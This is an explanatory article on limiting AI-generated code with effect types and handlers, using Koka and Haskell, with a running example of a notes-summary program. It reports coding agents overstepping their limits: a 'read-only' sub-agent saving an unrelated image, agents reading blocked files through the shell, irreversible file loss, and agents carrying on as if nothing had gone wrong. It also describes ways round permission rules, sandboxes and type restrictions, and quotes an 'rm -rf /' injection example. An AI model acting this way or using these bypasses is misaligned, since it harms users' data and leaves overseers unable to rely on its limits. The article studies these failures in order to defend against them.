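# Using effect types and effect handlers to limit what AI-generated code can do

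## Side effects and the case for checking code before it runs

An effect type is the part of a function's type that lists the side effects a call to the function may have, such as reading files or using the network. An effect handler is code wrapped around a running program that receives the program's requests for such actions and determines what each one does. Both come from programming language research, where they were meant to help people organize and reason about their own code. They now have another use, because language models write programs that often run on people's machines before anyone has read them. Effect types offer a way to establish, before such a program runs, which side effects it can have. Koka has both effect types and handlers, Haskell gets a similar result from its ordinary type system, and OCaml 5 has handlers but no effect types.

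### What a checker can know in advance

A function takes an input and returns a result. Anything else it does is a side effect, such as writing a file, sending data, or changing a value that other parts of the program use. Programmers call a function pure if it has no side effects.

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that reads notes.txt in a project folder and writes a shorter version to summary.txt. The model might return three lines:

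```
text  = read_file("notes.txt")
short = shorten(text)
write_file("summary.txt", short)
```

The function `shorten` keeps the first sentence of each paragraph and is pure. The other two lines each have a side effect. A bad version of the program has a fourth line, `send(address, text)`, which posts the notes to a web address. Both versions produce the same summary.txt, so someone who opens only that file cannot tell them apart. The task's *bound* is the set of side effects it needs, which here are reading one file and writing another. The *host program* is the trusted program that requests code from the model, checks it against the bound and runs it.

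A type describes what goes into a piece of code and what comes out. The type of `shorten` is text → text. A type checker reads the code without running it and rejects it if the parts do not fit, for instance if a line passes `shorten` a number. The checker is usually part of the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. In most languages, types do not include side effects, so someone could move the `send` line inside `shorten` and its type would still be text → text. With effect types, the checker also collects the side effects of everything a function calls, and the type of the altered `shorten` would list the network.

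The checker collects effects from every branch of the program, including branches that rarely run. If the bad version sent the notes only on the first of the month, a test on the twelfth would miss it, but the type would still list the network. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that types catch errors before the program runs, add no monitoring overhead, and give guarantees for all inputs instead of only the tested ones. But a checker will also reject a program whose `send` line sits behind a condition that is never true, because no general method can work out which lines a program will reach.

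Some facts are known only once a program is running. If the user types in the name of the file to summarize, a checker can establish beforehand that the program reads a file, but not which one. A check during the run has the actual name and can refuse it, but by then earlier lines have already run, and their effects can't always be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of it. This is a reason to settle as much as possible before the program runs, and to leave to a handler only the questions that depend on actual values.

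### Models that act by writing programs

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model specifies. In the simplest design, each action is a call to one tool, such as reading a file, and the model receives the result before it makes the next call. Odersky and colleagues describe an alternative in which the model writes a short program that combines several tools with loops and conditions. This takes fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the program is an explicit plan that someone can audit.

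*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a bibliography entry for the earliest paper on some topic, taken from a trusted database. A model that can write code can fetch all the entries and pick the one with the earliest year, while a model that has only fixed tools must read them one by one. But the model that can write code can also skip the database, make up an entry and add it to the bibliography with the language's standard file-writing function.

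Side effects of this kind can easily go unnoticed. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can give parts of a job to extra agents called sub-agents, and OpenAI's *Subagents* page suggests using one for each point of a code review. In the case *ETAS* cites, a sub-agent assigned a read-only review of pending code changes called the image-generation tool and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository, the folder that held the project. The repository was unchanged, so anyone who checked there would have concluded that the review had been read-only.

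The original report is an issue that a user called BenLink64 filed on Codex's GitHub page in 2026. The user suspected either a corrupted tool call or prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the model reads. A contributor classed it as model behavior. This is a single community bug report, and a stray picture does little harm, but the problem doesn't seem to be isolated. In *Generating unnecessary images*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, a reply to a similar complaint says GPT-5.2 sometimes uses the image tool unprompted and calls this "a known quirk". The case is useful because the job had an ordinary description, taking in changes and returning comments, which doesn't rule out creating a new file somewhere else on the disk.

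More serious cases follow the same pattern. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was recorded, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. People post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions, so these figures cannot show how often agents misbehave, but they are better evidence of how the existing limits fail.

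### The usual limits

The oldest limit is a fixed list of tools. The software around the model implements each tool, so it can check every call. For the notes task, it could offer one tool that reads notes.txt and another that writes summary.txt, and the model would have no way to reach the network. This gives strong control, but any computation the designer did not foresee needs another tool or more work by the model, and the lists get long. The *Codex Tool Reference* (2026), a snapshot of one session on August 31, lists 232 tool interfaces, including 89 for GitHub, 21 for Gmail and one for image generation. Coding agents also get a shell tool, which runs any command a person could type at a terminal, and the rules on the other tools do not apply to it. This gap played a part in 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. For example, an agent that could not read a file with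 the reading tool printed it with the shell command `cat`.

To close that gap, developers add permission rules that match the text of each command against patterns and then allow it, deny it or ask the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has about 150 such rules by default, and those in Codex run to 4,700 lines of code. But commands with different text can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that a ban on deleting files would have to cover `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. The software can also parse commands incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues mention a fault in Claude Code in March 2026, when it checked only the first of several chained commands against the list of forbidden ones. For the notes task, a rule against `curl`, a common program for transferring data over the web, would not stop `python summarize.py`, because the script's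 fourth line does not appear in the command.

Approval prompts depend on a person having both the attention and the information to decide, and there is evidence that people can lack either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The sample was not representative, but in the interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners also described how they came to click through familiar prompts because of tiredness or time pressure. Close attention may not help, because most prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Zhong and colleagues give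 the example of `cargo build`, the routine command for compiling a Rust project. If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, the command can read the user's private login key, yet the prompt looks the same as it does for a safe build.

One remedy, from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), is to run the command in isolation first and show the approver what it did, such as reading a file of secrets or trying to open a connection. This is much more informative than a command line, but it covers only a single run. The program that sends the notes only on the first of the month would pass if it were tested on the twelfth.

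The last of the usual limits is the operating-system sandbox, which denies a running program access to files or the network, regardless of the program's language or what the command looked like. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes one for macOS, Linux and Windows. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only in the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page. These defaults would stop the bad version of the notes program, and the sandbox is probably the best of the four limits.

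A sandbox gives only coarse control. Inside the permitted folder, the program can do anything, including overwrite notes.txt. A sandbox also takes no account of what the data means, so it cannot enforce a rule such as Zhou and colleagues' example that customer A's data must never go to customer B. It can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of poorly fitting sandboxes, including some that blocked test suites and builds. The agent software then typically offers to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, so the user is back to approving commands, and after enough of these prompts people turn the sandbox off. Of the six coding agents in the study, two had a sandbox on by default, three had one that users had to turn on, and one had none.

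### The argument in five premises

Effect types would do something that none of these limits does. They would check what a program can do, not the text of a command, before the program starts, and they could set different limits for different parts of the same program. The hope is that the host program can run a model's code that nobody has read and be sure that its side effects stay within the bound. In the running example, the bad version would never start. The argument for this guarantee needs five premises.

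1. An accepted program has only the side effects that its type lists. This is a claim about the language and its compiler. Most practical languages have features that let code get around its own type, or call code in another language that the checker cannot inspect, and one such feature in the model's hands is enough to hide the `send` line.

2. Every action that matters appears in a type or passes through a handler. Odersky and colleagues call their version of this "capability completeness", a capability being a value that a program must hold before it can use a resource. They make an exception for effects that the system can contain while the program runs. The Codex picture shows what an omission looks like: if the type of an image tool mentions only the picture it returns, the checker will accept a "read-only" program that saves files.

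3. The type can express the bound that is wanted. A type that lists only "reads files" covers notes.txt and the user's private login key alike. For the notes task the type would have to get down to particular files, or a handler would have to make up the difference by checking each name during the run.

4. The host program, not the model, sets the bound. If the model could choose the type as well as the code, the bad version could arrive with a perfectly accurate type that lists the network, and the checker would have no grounds to reject it. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built, the programmer fixes the expected type in trusted code. If the model's program does not match, the type error goes back to the model, which tries again.

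5. Models can write programs that pass the check and still do the job. A program that does nothing at all satisfies any bound, so a perfect safety record means little without a count of finished tasks. Here the early evidence is mixed. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance when agents had to write code that tracks capabilities, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that enforcing their policies ruled out some legitimate work along with the attacks.

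## Effect types, as Koka has them

The first premise, that an accepted program has only the side effects its type lists, depends on the rules a checker uses to work out those effects. The rules are short, and the idea behind them goes back to *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988), in which John Lucassen and David Gifford gave each expression an effect as well as a type, and let a function's effect depend on the functions it receives as arguments. Leijen's technical report *Koka* (2013) credits them with the early work that others later extended.

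Koka is a research language developed at Microsoft Research under Daan Leijen. It is a good language for learning about effect types because it writes them as lists of plain names and its compiler infers them.

### The judgment and four rules

An ordinary type checker establishes facts of the form "expression e has type t". A checker for effects establishes a slightly longer fact, "expression e has type t and effect row r", which this section writes as `e : t | r`. (The full notation, Γ ⊢ e : t | r, adds a list Γ of the variables in scope and their types.)

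A row is a list of labels in angle brackets. If e has the row `<exn,fsys>`, evaluating e may throw an exception or use the file system. If e has the empty row, `<>`, evaluating it only computes its result. The order of the labels doesn't matter. A row is an upper limit on an expression's effects, so an expression with `fsys` in its row might never open a file.

The published paper, Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, gives rules for deriving these facts. Four of them, slightly simplified, do most of the work:

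```
constant   5 : int | r                          for any row r

function   if    body : t2 | r                  when x has type t1
           then  fn(x) body : t1 -> r t2 | s    for any row s

call       if    f : t1 -> r t2 | r   and   a : t1 | r
           then  f(a) : t2 | r

sequence   if    e1 : t1 | r   and   e2 : t2 | r
           then  e1; e2 : t2 | r
```

A constant has no effects, but the rule lets the checker pick any row for it, not just `<>`, because it is always safe to assume more effects than occur. The call rule depends on this freedom.

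The function rule is the important one. Defining a function does not run its body, so the body's row goes on the function's arrow. For example, creating the function `fn() send(address, text)` sends nothing, and the row of that expression can be empty. The function's type is `() -> <exn,net> ()`, so it takes no input, returns no useful value, and when called may use the network or throw an exception, for instance if the connection fails. A program can put the function in a list or pass it to another function, and the labels remain part of its type. An expression that calls it has both labels in its row.

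In the call rule, a single row r has to cover evaluating f, evaluating the argument, and running the body of f. Textbooks usually add the three effects together. *Lecture 26* (Park, 2026) defines an effect as a set of labels and gives a call the union of the three sets. A conditional likewise gets the union of the effects of its condition and both branches, so a `send` that runs only on the first of the month still counts. Koka instead uses one row large enough to cover all three effects of a call, which gives the same answer in simple cases. If the argument may throw and the function may read a file, the call gets `<exn,fsys>`.

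The sequence rule needs no separate justification, because Leijen treats a sequence as shorthand for a call. "Let x be e1, then do e2" means "call `fn(x) e2` with the argument e1".

Koka's types can record effects on function arrows alone because Koka evaluates arguments before it makes a call. A function that takes an `int` therefore receives an integer, not a computation that might still print something or fail. Only calls have effects, and GFX::Monk's *I'm excited about Koka* (2025), a programmer's account, makes the same point: "There is no such thing as an io value."

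### Koka's labels

The current source of Koka's standard library declares these built-in labels, mostly in Koka's *std/core* and Koka's *std/core/types*:

| Label | What a call may do |
|---|---|
| `exn` | throw an exception |
| `div` | diverge, meaning run forever |
| `ndet` | give different results for the same input |
| `console` | use the console, for instance to print |
| `fsys` | access the file system |
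| `net` | access the network |
| `ui` | access the graphics system |
| `blocking` | block while it waits for something |
| `alloc<h>`, `read<h>`, `write<h>` | create, read or change mutable values in a region of memory h, called a heap |

Programs can declare further labels of their own, which effect handlers then deal with. Koka also has short names for common rows. Written out in full, the main ones are:

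```
total  =  <>
pure   =  <exn,div>
st<h>  =  <read<h>,write<h>,alloc<h>>
io     =  <exn,div,ndet,console,net,fsys,ui,st<global>>
```

The `io` row includes nearly every effect, but not `blocking`. The separate labels for files and the network are an improvement on the 2014 paper. There, `io` stood for any input or output, so no row could allow the notes program to read a file but forbid it to send one. The labels are still coarse, since `fsys` covers every file on the disk.

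In Koka, a `pure` function may still throw an exception or never finish. Leijen chose the name because Haskell programmers use "purity" in this sense. According to a comment in the library, the only guarantee is that such a function always returns the same result for the same arguments, if it returns one. So a `pure` function can't post anyone's notes to the web, but it can hang the program that called it, or abort a job after the surrounding code has written the first of two files to disk. The effect row `total` rules out exceptions and nontermination too.

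### Inference and row variables

A Koka programmer can leave out the effect rows because the compiler infers them. For a function that squares a number, the compiler infers that it is total. If the programmer adds a line that prints, the compiler infers `console`, and nothing else in the code has to change. A check on generated code therefore doesn't depend on the model having annotated its program accurately, or at all.

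Some functions have no fixed row. The library function `map` applies another function to every element of a list, and its effects depend on what that other function does. Its type is:

```
map : (list<a>, (a) -> e b) -> e list<b>
```

Here `a` and `b` stand for any types, and `e` is a row variable, which stands for any row. The call to `map` has the same row as the function passed to it. If the notes program maps a total function over its paragraphs, the call is total, but if the function sends each paragraph to a web address, the call gets `net`. `map` adds no label itself, not even `div`, because the list it works through gets shorter at every step, so it must finish. A model therefore can't hide a `send` by having a trusted library function call it.

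Things get harder when a function takes two other functions. Koka's `while` is an ordinary library function that takes a condition and a loop body:

```
while : (() -> <div|e> bool, () -> <div|e> ()) -> <div|e> ()
```

The row `<div|e>` means `div` plus whatever `e` stands for. A row that ends in a variable is *open*, and one that doesn't, such as `<exn,fsys>`, is *closed*.

Leijen rejected the seemingly more natural design, in which the condition has a row e1, the body has a row e2, and the loop has their union, because inference then runs into equations such as e1 ∪ e2 = e3 ∪ e4, which have no unique solution. An earlier version of Koka used inequalities between rows instead, but the types became hard to read in practice. The combination can also make inference undecidable, meaning no algorithm gets every case right.

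`while` requires its condition and body to have the same effect row, but they can still perform different effects because open rows can be extended to match. Leijen's slides, *koka*, give the example of a loop whose condition draws a random number and whose body throws an exception. The compiler infers open rows for both, `<ndet|e1>` for the condition and `<exn|e2>` for the body. It can then choose e1 and e2 so that both rows become `<ndet,exn,div|e3>`, and the loop type-checks.

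Type theorists call this process of making two types equal *unification*. For rows, it works one label at a time. The compiler takes the first label in one row and looks for it in the other. If it finds the label, it removes it from both rows and continues with the rest. If the label is missing but the other row ends in a variable, the compiler extends the variable to include the label. If the label is missing and the other row is closed, the compiler reports a type error. The bad version of the notes program will fail at this step.

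Open rows everywhere would make types tedious to read, so Koka displays a named function's type with a closed row where it can, and opens the row again each time the program uses the function. Leijen proved in a 2013 report that the inference algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that what it infers follows from the typing rules and that it finds a type whenever the rules allow one.

### Why a label can appear twice

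Unlike the elements of a set, labels in a Koka row can repeat, and `<exn,exn>` is a different row from `<exn>`. Two lines that may both throw do not cause this, since they share one row. Repeated labels come up when code catches exceptions. Koka's *std/core/exn* gives `try` this type:

```
try : (action : () -> <exn|e> a, hndl : (exception) -> e a) -> e a
```

The action may throw, and `hndl` handles the exception, so the whole call has the row `e`, which is the action's row with one `exn` removed. The section on effect handlers explains how the removal works. If `hndl` can also throw, then `e` itself contains `exn`, and the action's row contains it twice. `try` removes one copy and leaves the other, which is correct because an exception can still escape.

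Duplicates also keep inference simple. Suppose the compiler has to match `<exn|e>` against `<exn>`. If rows were sets, `e` could be empty or `<exn>`, and the compiler would have to guess or track extra conditions. With duplicates allowed, `e` must be empty.

Koka's effect types cannot express "any effects except `net`". Some other systems can, because they attach a flag to each label that marks it as present or absent. In Koka, the programmer has to list what is allowed. Leijen concedes that this is less modular, but had not found it to be a problem in practice. For limiting generated code, a list of what is allowed seems better, because if a library author introduces a new label, code that uses it exceeds the bound until somebody adds the label to the list.

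### Hiding local state

Programs often build up a result in a variable that changes as they go. Here is a way to write `shorten`, supposing that `paragraphs` and `first-sentence` are total functions:

```
fun shorten(text : string)
  var out := ""
  paragraphs(text).foreach fn(p)
    out := out ++ first-sentence(p)
  out
```

The body changes memory, which is a side effect. But `out` is created when the function starts and nothing can reach it after the function returns, so a caller can't tell this version from one without a variable. Koka drops the effect label in such cases and gives `shorten` the type `string -> total string`.

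For mutable cells in general, the library does this with a function called `run`, which the compiler inserts by itself where it can:

```
run : (forall<h> () -> <alloc<h>,read<h>,write<h>|e> a) -> e a
```

The `forall<h>` makes this safe. The action has to work for any heap h, so h can't appear in the type of its result, in the rest of its row, or in the types of variables from outside. An action that creates a cell and returns it has the result type `ref<h,int>`, which mentions h, so the compiler doesn't hide the effect. Leijen's 2013 report has a subtler example, a function that adds 1 to a counter defined outside it. If `run` could hide that effect, the function would look total even though it changes the counter. Because the counter's type mentions its heap, the effect label has to stay.

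This prevents one way of evading a bound. If a model wrote a version of `shorten` that left a copy of the notes in a global variable for another function to read, the effect row of `shorten` would include a write to the global heap.

Hiding local state also keeps rows short enough to be useful. Leijen wrote a complete processor for Markdown, a text format, in Koka. Many of its internal functions use mutable buffers for speed, but the compiler inferred that almost all of them were total. Only a handful of functions at the top had side effects, such as reading the input files. One would want roughly the same from model-written code, though this is only one program, and the language's designer wrote it.

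### Typing the notes program

The notes program uses two functions from Koka's *std/os/file*, apart from `shorten`. With an optional argument left out, the types are:

```
read-text-file  : (path) -> <exn,fsys> string
write-text-file : (path, string) -> <exn,fsys> ()
shorten         : (string) -> total string
send            : (string, string) -> <exn,net> ()
```

The last one is made up. Koka's index of standard libraries lists no module for networking, so `send` stands for a function that someone else has supplied and labelled with `net`. In Koka, the good version of the program is:

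```
fun summarize()
  val text  = read-text-file(path("notes.txt"))
  val short = shorten(text)
  write-text-file(path("summary.txt"), short)
```

The bad version has a fourth line, `send(address, text)`. The compiler goes through the lines in order:

| Line | Result | Labels on the function's arrow | Row of the program so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-text-file(...)` | `string` | `exn`, `fsys` | `<exn,fsys>` |
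| `shorten(text)` | `string` | none | `<exn,fsys>` |
| `write-text-file(...)` | `()` | `exn`, `fsys` | `<exn,fsys>` |
| `send(address, text)`, bad version only | `()` | `exn`, `net` | `<exn,fsys,net>` |

On the first line, the file name is a constant and `path` only converts it, so neither contributes a label. The compiler opens the row of `read-text-file` to `<exn,fsys|e1>`. On the second line, `shorten` has an empty row, which opens to a bare variable e2. The sequence rule requires both lines to have the same row, so e2 becomes `<exn,fsys|e1>`. The third line is the last and adds no labels to e1, so the compiler infers the type `() -> <exn,fsys> ()` for the good version.

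The fourth line of the bad version has the row `<exn,net|e4>`, which has to match `<exn,fsys|e1>`. Both rows contain `exn`. To supply the missing effects, e4 expands to include `fsys` and e1 expands to include `net`. The resulting type is `() -> <exn,fsys,net> ()`.

So far the compiler has rejected nothing. The bad version fails only when it meets a type that somebody else wrote, for example in a function of the host program that runs generated tasks:

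```
fun run-task( task : () -> <exn,fsys> () )
```

If the host program passes the bad version to `run-task`, the compiler must match `<exn,fsys,net|e>` against `<exn,fsys>`. It removes `exn` and then `fsys` from both, which leaves `<net|e>` to match against `<>`. These can't match, because the variable `e` can only add labels, and the closed row has no variable to extend with `net`. Compilation stops with a type error before the program runs.

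The row in `run-task` has to be closed. If it were `<exn,fsys|e>`, the compiler would set `e` to `<net>` and accept the program.

Rearranging the code doesn't remove the label from the bad version. If the model moves `send` into `shorten`, the label comes from the second line instead of the fourth. If the model stores a function that calls `send` in a mutable cell and calls it ten lines later, the cell's type includes the function's type, so the label is still there when the program retrieves the function.

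Leijen used the same mechanism for a different purpose in 2013. A web application runs partly on a server and partly in the user's browser, and programmers can easily call a server function from browser code by accident. Leijen wrote a function that takes both parts and gives the browser part the closed row `<dom,div>`, where `dom` covers changes to the web page. If the browser code calls `print`, its row must include `console`, which the closed row doesn't allow, so the compiler rejects the program. This is a close precedent, but the programmers were trying to avoid mistakes and had no reason to try to get around the check.

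The bound in `run-task` can also be too tight. If `shorten` used a `while` loop, it would get the label `div`, and the compiler would reject the good version as well, even if the loop always finished. A host program that does not need a guarantee of termination should allow `<exn,div,fsys>` and set a time limit.

### What the soundness results promise

Leijen's 2014 paper proves several theorems about what a row means. The basic one is that if the rules give a complete program a type and a row, the program either runs forever or ends in an answer with that same type and row. It never gets stuck on a senseless operation such as adding a number to a string. The main lemma in the proof is that each step of evaluation preserves the type and row.

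The results about labels build on this. If `exn` is not in the row, the program never ends with an uncaught exception, though it may still throw exceptions that it catches. If the state label for a heap is not in the row, any changes the program makes to that heap are invisible from outside. If `div` is not in the row, the program terminates. This result is the strongest, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. Its proof needs a different method because a program that loops forever can keep its type and row at every step.

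These theorems are about a small model of Koka whose only labels are exceptions, divergence and state. The notes example needs a guarantee that a program without `net` in its row never uses the network, and no theorem proves this. There is still a good argument for it. The rules treat `net` like any other label, and only handling can remove a label, so a program whose row lacks `net` should never call a function that has `net` on its arrow unless something handles `net` first. But the lowest-level functions are written in C or JavaScript, and someone wrote their rows by hand. If that person forgot to include `net`, the compiler can't detect the mistake.

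In the model, exceptions can carry only simple values, not functions, and Leijen says the termination theorem would fail otherwise. In the current library, an exception contains a message and an `info` field. Other modules can add new cases to that field's type, and the type's declaration doesn't prevent those cases from containing functions. If Koka enforces the restriction, it must do so in the compiler.

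The model also treats every read from mutable memory as a possible source of divergence. If a function calls whatever is stored in a cell, and the program then stores that function in the same cell, the function calls itself forever without any visible recursion. The real compiler adds `div` only if the value being read might contain a function that uses the same heap, so the theorem does not quite cover what Koka does.

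For visible recursion, Koka has a termination checker, which looks for an argument that gets smaller at every call. Leijen describes it as limited and fragile. If the checker can't establish that a function terminates, it adds `div`, which is safe even when the function does terminate. However, the library sometimes bypasses this check. The counting loop `for` passes its counter through a function named `pretend-decreasing`, so `for` has no `div` in its row. Leaving out `div` is obviously correct in this case, because the counter stops at a fixed number, but the compiler relies on the programmer's assertion instead of verifying it. Koka has similar functions that dismiss other effects, and generated code must not be able to call them.

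Finally, these are proofs on paper. According to a note at the top of the 2013 report, an earlier version contained a wrong lemma and mistakes in several proofs. The proofs also predate Koka's effect handlers, which *Type Directed Compilation of Row-typed Algebraic Effects* (Leijen, 2016) added to the same kind of rows. In the current library, even `exn` is an effect of this newer kind. None of this is a reason to think that Koka's rows are wrong, but they are more trustworthy as a design than as a guarantee about any particular release of the compiler.

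### The state of the language

Koka is usable but immature. In the README as of version 3.1.3 (January 2025), Leijen describes Koka v3 as a research language that is "not quite ready for production use". The compiler is fairly advanced. According to Microsoft's project page, it produces C code that needs no garbage collector (a component that reclaims unused memory while a program runs).

Koka's libraries are limited. The standard ones cover files, directories, running other programs, text and dates, and include parallel tasks marked as experimental. GFX::Monk reports that support for asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a reply, is in a separate community library and works only when Koka compiles to JavaScript. Someone who wanted to run model-written Koka today would have to write much of the interface to the outside world themselves, including `send`,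 and would be responsible for giving each function the correct effect row.

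## Haskell: effects confined by IO and restricted monads

Koka records effects in an extra part of a function's type, while Haskell, an older functional language, marks side effects in the type of the function's result. With a small library, a host program can use this to limit the side effects of generated code.

### Values and actions

In Haskell, a function of type `Int -> String` can only compute a string. A function that also reads a file or prints something has a type such as `Int -> IO String`. A value of type `IO String` is an *action*, which produces a string each time the program runs it and may have side effects. Creating an action doesn't run it, just as creating Koka's `fn() send(address, text)` sends nothing. A Haskell program runs one action, `main`, and any other action runs only as part of `main`.

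Haskell separates evaluating expressions from performing side effects so that programmers can replace a name with the expression that defines it without changing what the program does. The manual for *Bluefin*, a Haskell effect library, shows how this fails in Python. Its example program asks for a first name, then a second name, and builds a greeting that uses the first name twice. Replacing the variable `first_name` with the call that reads it makes the program ask for the second name before asking twice for the first. Haskell can allow such replacements everywhere only if evaluating an ordinary expression has no side effects.

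Actions still need an order, and Haskell provides it through an interface called a *monad*. Two of its functions matter here:

```
pure  :: a -> m a
(>>=) :: m a -> (a -> m b) -> m b
```

`m` stands for `IO` or some other type of computation. `pure` makes an action that has no effects and produces the given value. `>>=` joins an action to a function that takes its result and returns the next action. Both actions and their combination must have the same `m`. The interface has no function from `m a` back to `a`, so code that uses the result of an `IO` action ends up in `IO` too.

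Zhou and colleagues rely on this in an example of a calculator on a public website. The host program asks a model for a Haskell program of type `Int`. A malicious user asks the calculator to delete all files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, and the model might write:

```
do system "rm -rf /"
   return (factorial 5)
```

The function `system` returns an IO action that runs a shell command, so the program has type `IO Int`. The checker expects `Int` and rejects it. Zhou and colleagues say that one part of type IO forces the whole program into IO. This is slightly too strong, because `let wipe = system "rm -rf /" in factorial 5` contains an IO action but has type `Int`. It never runs `wipe`, so it returns 120 and deletes nothing.

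In ordinary Haskell, the type `Int` doesn't rule out exceptions, although they say it does. Both `error "stop"` and an infinite loop can have any type, including `Int`. The guarantee is therefore what Koka calls `pure`, not `total`, and the host program still needs a time limit and a way to catch exceptions.

### One label for every outside action

The notes program needs files, so it has to be in IO:

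```
summarize :: IO ()
summarize = do
  text <- readFile "notes.txt"
  let short = shorten text
  writeFile "summary.txt" short
```

A line with `<-`, which is shorthand for `>>=`, runs an action and names the result, while `let` names an ordinary value. `shorten` has type `String -> String`, so it can't send the notes anywhere, and nobody has to read its code to rule out a leak there.

`IO` puts almost no limit on what the rest of the program can do. If `send` has type `String -> String -> IO ()`, the bad version with its fourth line also has type `IO ()`, and so does a program that wipes the disk. A contributor to *Why use an effect system?*, a thread on Haskell's discussion forum, complains that "IO doesn't tell you much", since it could mean files, network requests or a database. The `io` label in Koka's 2014 paper had the same fault, and Koka fixed it by splitting the label. Haskell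 programmers can instead define their own type that permits less than `IO`.

### A restricted monad in full

The standard example comes from GHC's *Safe Haskell*, a chapter in the user guide of the main Haskell compiler. It concerns plugins from untrusted and possibly malicious third parties, which is close to the situation with model-written code. The application accepts only plugins that export an action of type `RIO ()`, where RIO is a restricted version of IO. Here is a slightly simplified version of the module that defines it, with a path check for the notes task filled in and two routine definitions left out:

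```
module RIO (RIO, runRIO, rioReadFile, rioWriteFile) where

newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO (IO a)

runRIO :: RIO a -> IO a
runRIO (UnsafeRIO action) = action

instance Monad RIO where
  UnsafeRIO m >>= next = UnsafeRIO (m >>= \x -> runRIO (next x))

pathOK :: FilePath -> Bool
pathOK path = path `elem` ["notes.txt", "summary.txt"]

rioReadFile :: FilePath -> RIO String
rioReadFile path =
  if pathOK path then UnsafeRIO (readFile path) else pure ""

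rioWriteFile :: FilePath -> String -> RIO ()
rioWriteFile path text =
  if pathOK path then UnsafeRIO (writeFile path text) else pure ()
```

The `newtype` line declares `RIO a`, a wrapper that contains only an `IO a` but that the type checker treats as a different type. The constructor, `UnsafeRIO`, is the function that puts an IO action into the wrapper. The first line lists what other modules may use, and it omits `UnsafeRIO`. Other modules can therefore get RIO actions only from the two file functions, `pure`, and combinations of these. They can also use `runRIO`, which the host program needs to run the finished task, but it only takes an action out of the wrapper.

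The guide's code appears to let code bypass the restriction, because it exports `runRIO` as a named field of the wrapper. In Haskell, any module that imports a field can use it to update a value, even without access to the constructor. A model could write `(pure ()) { runRIO = send address text }` and get an unrestricted action of type `RIO ()`. If `runRIO` is an ordinary function, as above, that expression doesn't compile.

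The notes program changes only in its type and in the names of two functions:

```
summarize :: RIO ()
summarize = do
  text <- rioReadFile "notes.txt"
  let short = shorten text
  rioWriteFile "summary.txt" short
  send address text                  -- bad version only
```

The good version type-checks. In the bad version, the compiler has to join the third line to the fourth with `>>=`, which needs the same `m` on both sides. The third line has type `RIO ()` and the fourth has type `IO ()`, so compilation stops there with a type error.

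The obvious ways around this also fail. If the model writes `UnsafeRIO (send address text)`, the compiler reports that the constructor is not in scope. If the model moves `send` into `shorten`, the type of `shorten` becomes `String -> IO String`, so `short` is an action rather than text and can't be passed to `rioWriteFile`. If the program ends with `pure (send address text)`, it returns the action without running it, but its type is then `RIO (IO ())` instead of the `RIO ()` that the host program requires. This all assumes that the model can't use escape hatches such as `unsafePerformIO`, which turns an `IO a` into a plain `a`. GHC's Safe mode forbids them.

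The types do not restrict which files a program can name. A program that calls `rioReadFile` on the user's private login key type-checks, and only `pathOK` stops it, at run time. In the guide's version, a refused read returns an empty string and a refused write does nothing, in both cases without notifying the program. If a model misspelled notes.txt, the program would write an empty summary and appear to succeed. Throwing an exception would be better. The same check also covers both reading and writing, so the program is allowed to overwrite notes.txt. Separate checks would prevent that.

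Zhou and colleagues use the same construction for their bibliography task. Their `BibIO` type has three operations: searching a database, fetching an entry, and appending it to a file. The standard `writeFile` doesn't type-check as a `BibIO` action.

### Getting back a list of effects

A restricted monad works well for one task, but it doesn't combine with others. If one library defines a monad for files and another defines one for logging, `>>=` can't join a file action to a logging action. Someone would have to write a third monad that offers both. Haskell's effect libraries avoid this by giving a computation a type that lists its effects.

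The older form is known as *mtl style*, after a library called mtl. Rybczak, in *Handling effects in monadic computations (with no surprises)*, describes such an effect as a type class plus several monads that implement it. A type class is a named set of operations that a type may support. For the notes task, it could be:

```
class Monad m => MonadFiles m where
  readText  :: FilePath -> m String
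  writeText :: FilePath -> String -> m ()

summarize :: MonadFiles m => m ()
```

The last line declares that `summarize` works in every monad `m` that has these two operations. It can't call `send`, because `m` might not be IO. A function that also needs logging gets a second constraint, `(MonadFiles m, MonadLog m) => m ()`. The class `MonadIO` allows raw IO through its one operation, `liftIO`, which turns any IO action into an `m` action, so the bound holds only if `MonadIO` isn't among the constraints. The host program must also require the generated code to work for every `m`, because code that could choose `m` could choose IO.

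Andrzej Rybczak's library effectful replaces the classes with an explicit list. Its computations have type `Eff es a`, where `es` is a type-level list of effects, and the constraint `FileSystem :> es` means that `FileSystem` is in the list. Internally, `Eff` is a wrapper around IO, like RIO. The effect `IOE` permits every IO action, so a list such as `[FileSystem, Log, IOE]` restricts a program no more than plain IO does. The main module's documentation on Hackage, *Effectful*, calls `IOE` "too liberal" for application code and recommends it only inside the handlers of narrower effects.

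`IOE` can easily get in by accident. The function that carries out file operations, `runFileSystem`, needs `IOE` itself, because it has to reach the real disk. A host program could run a task like this:

```
runTask :: Eff '[FileSystem] () -> IO ()
runTask task = runEff (runFileSystem (inject task))
```

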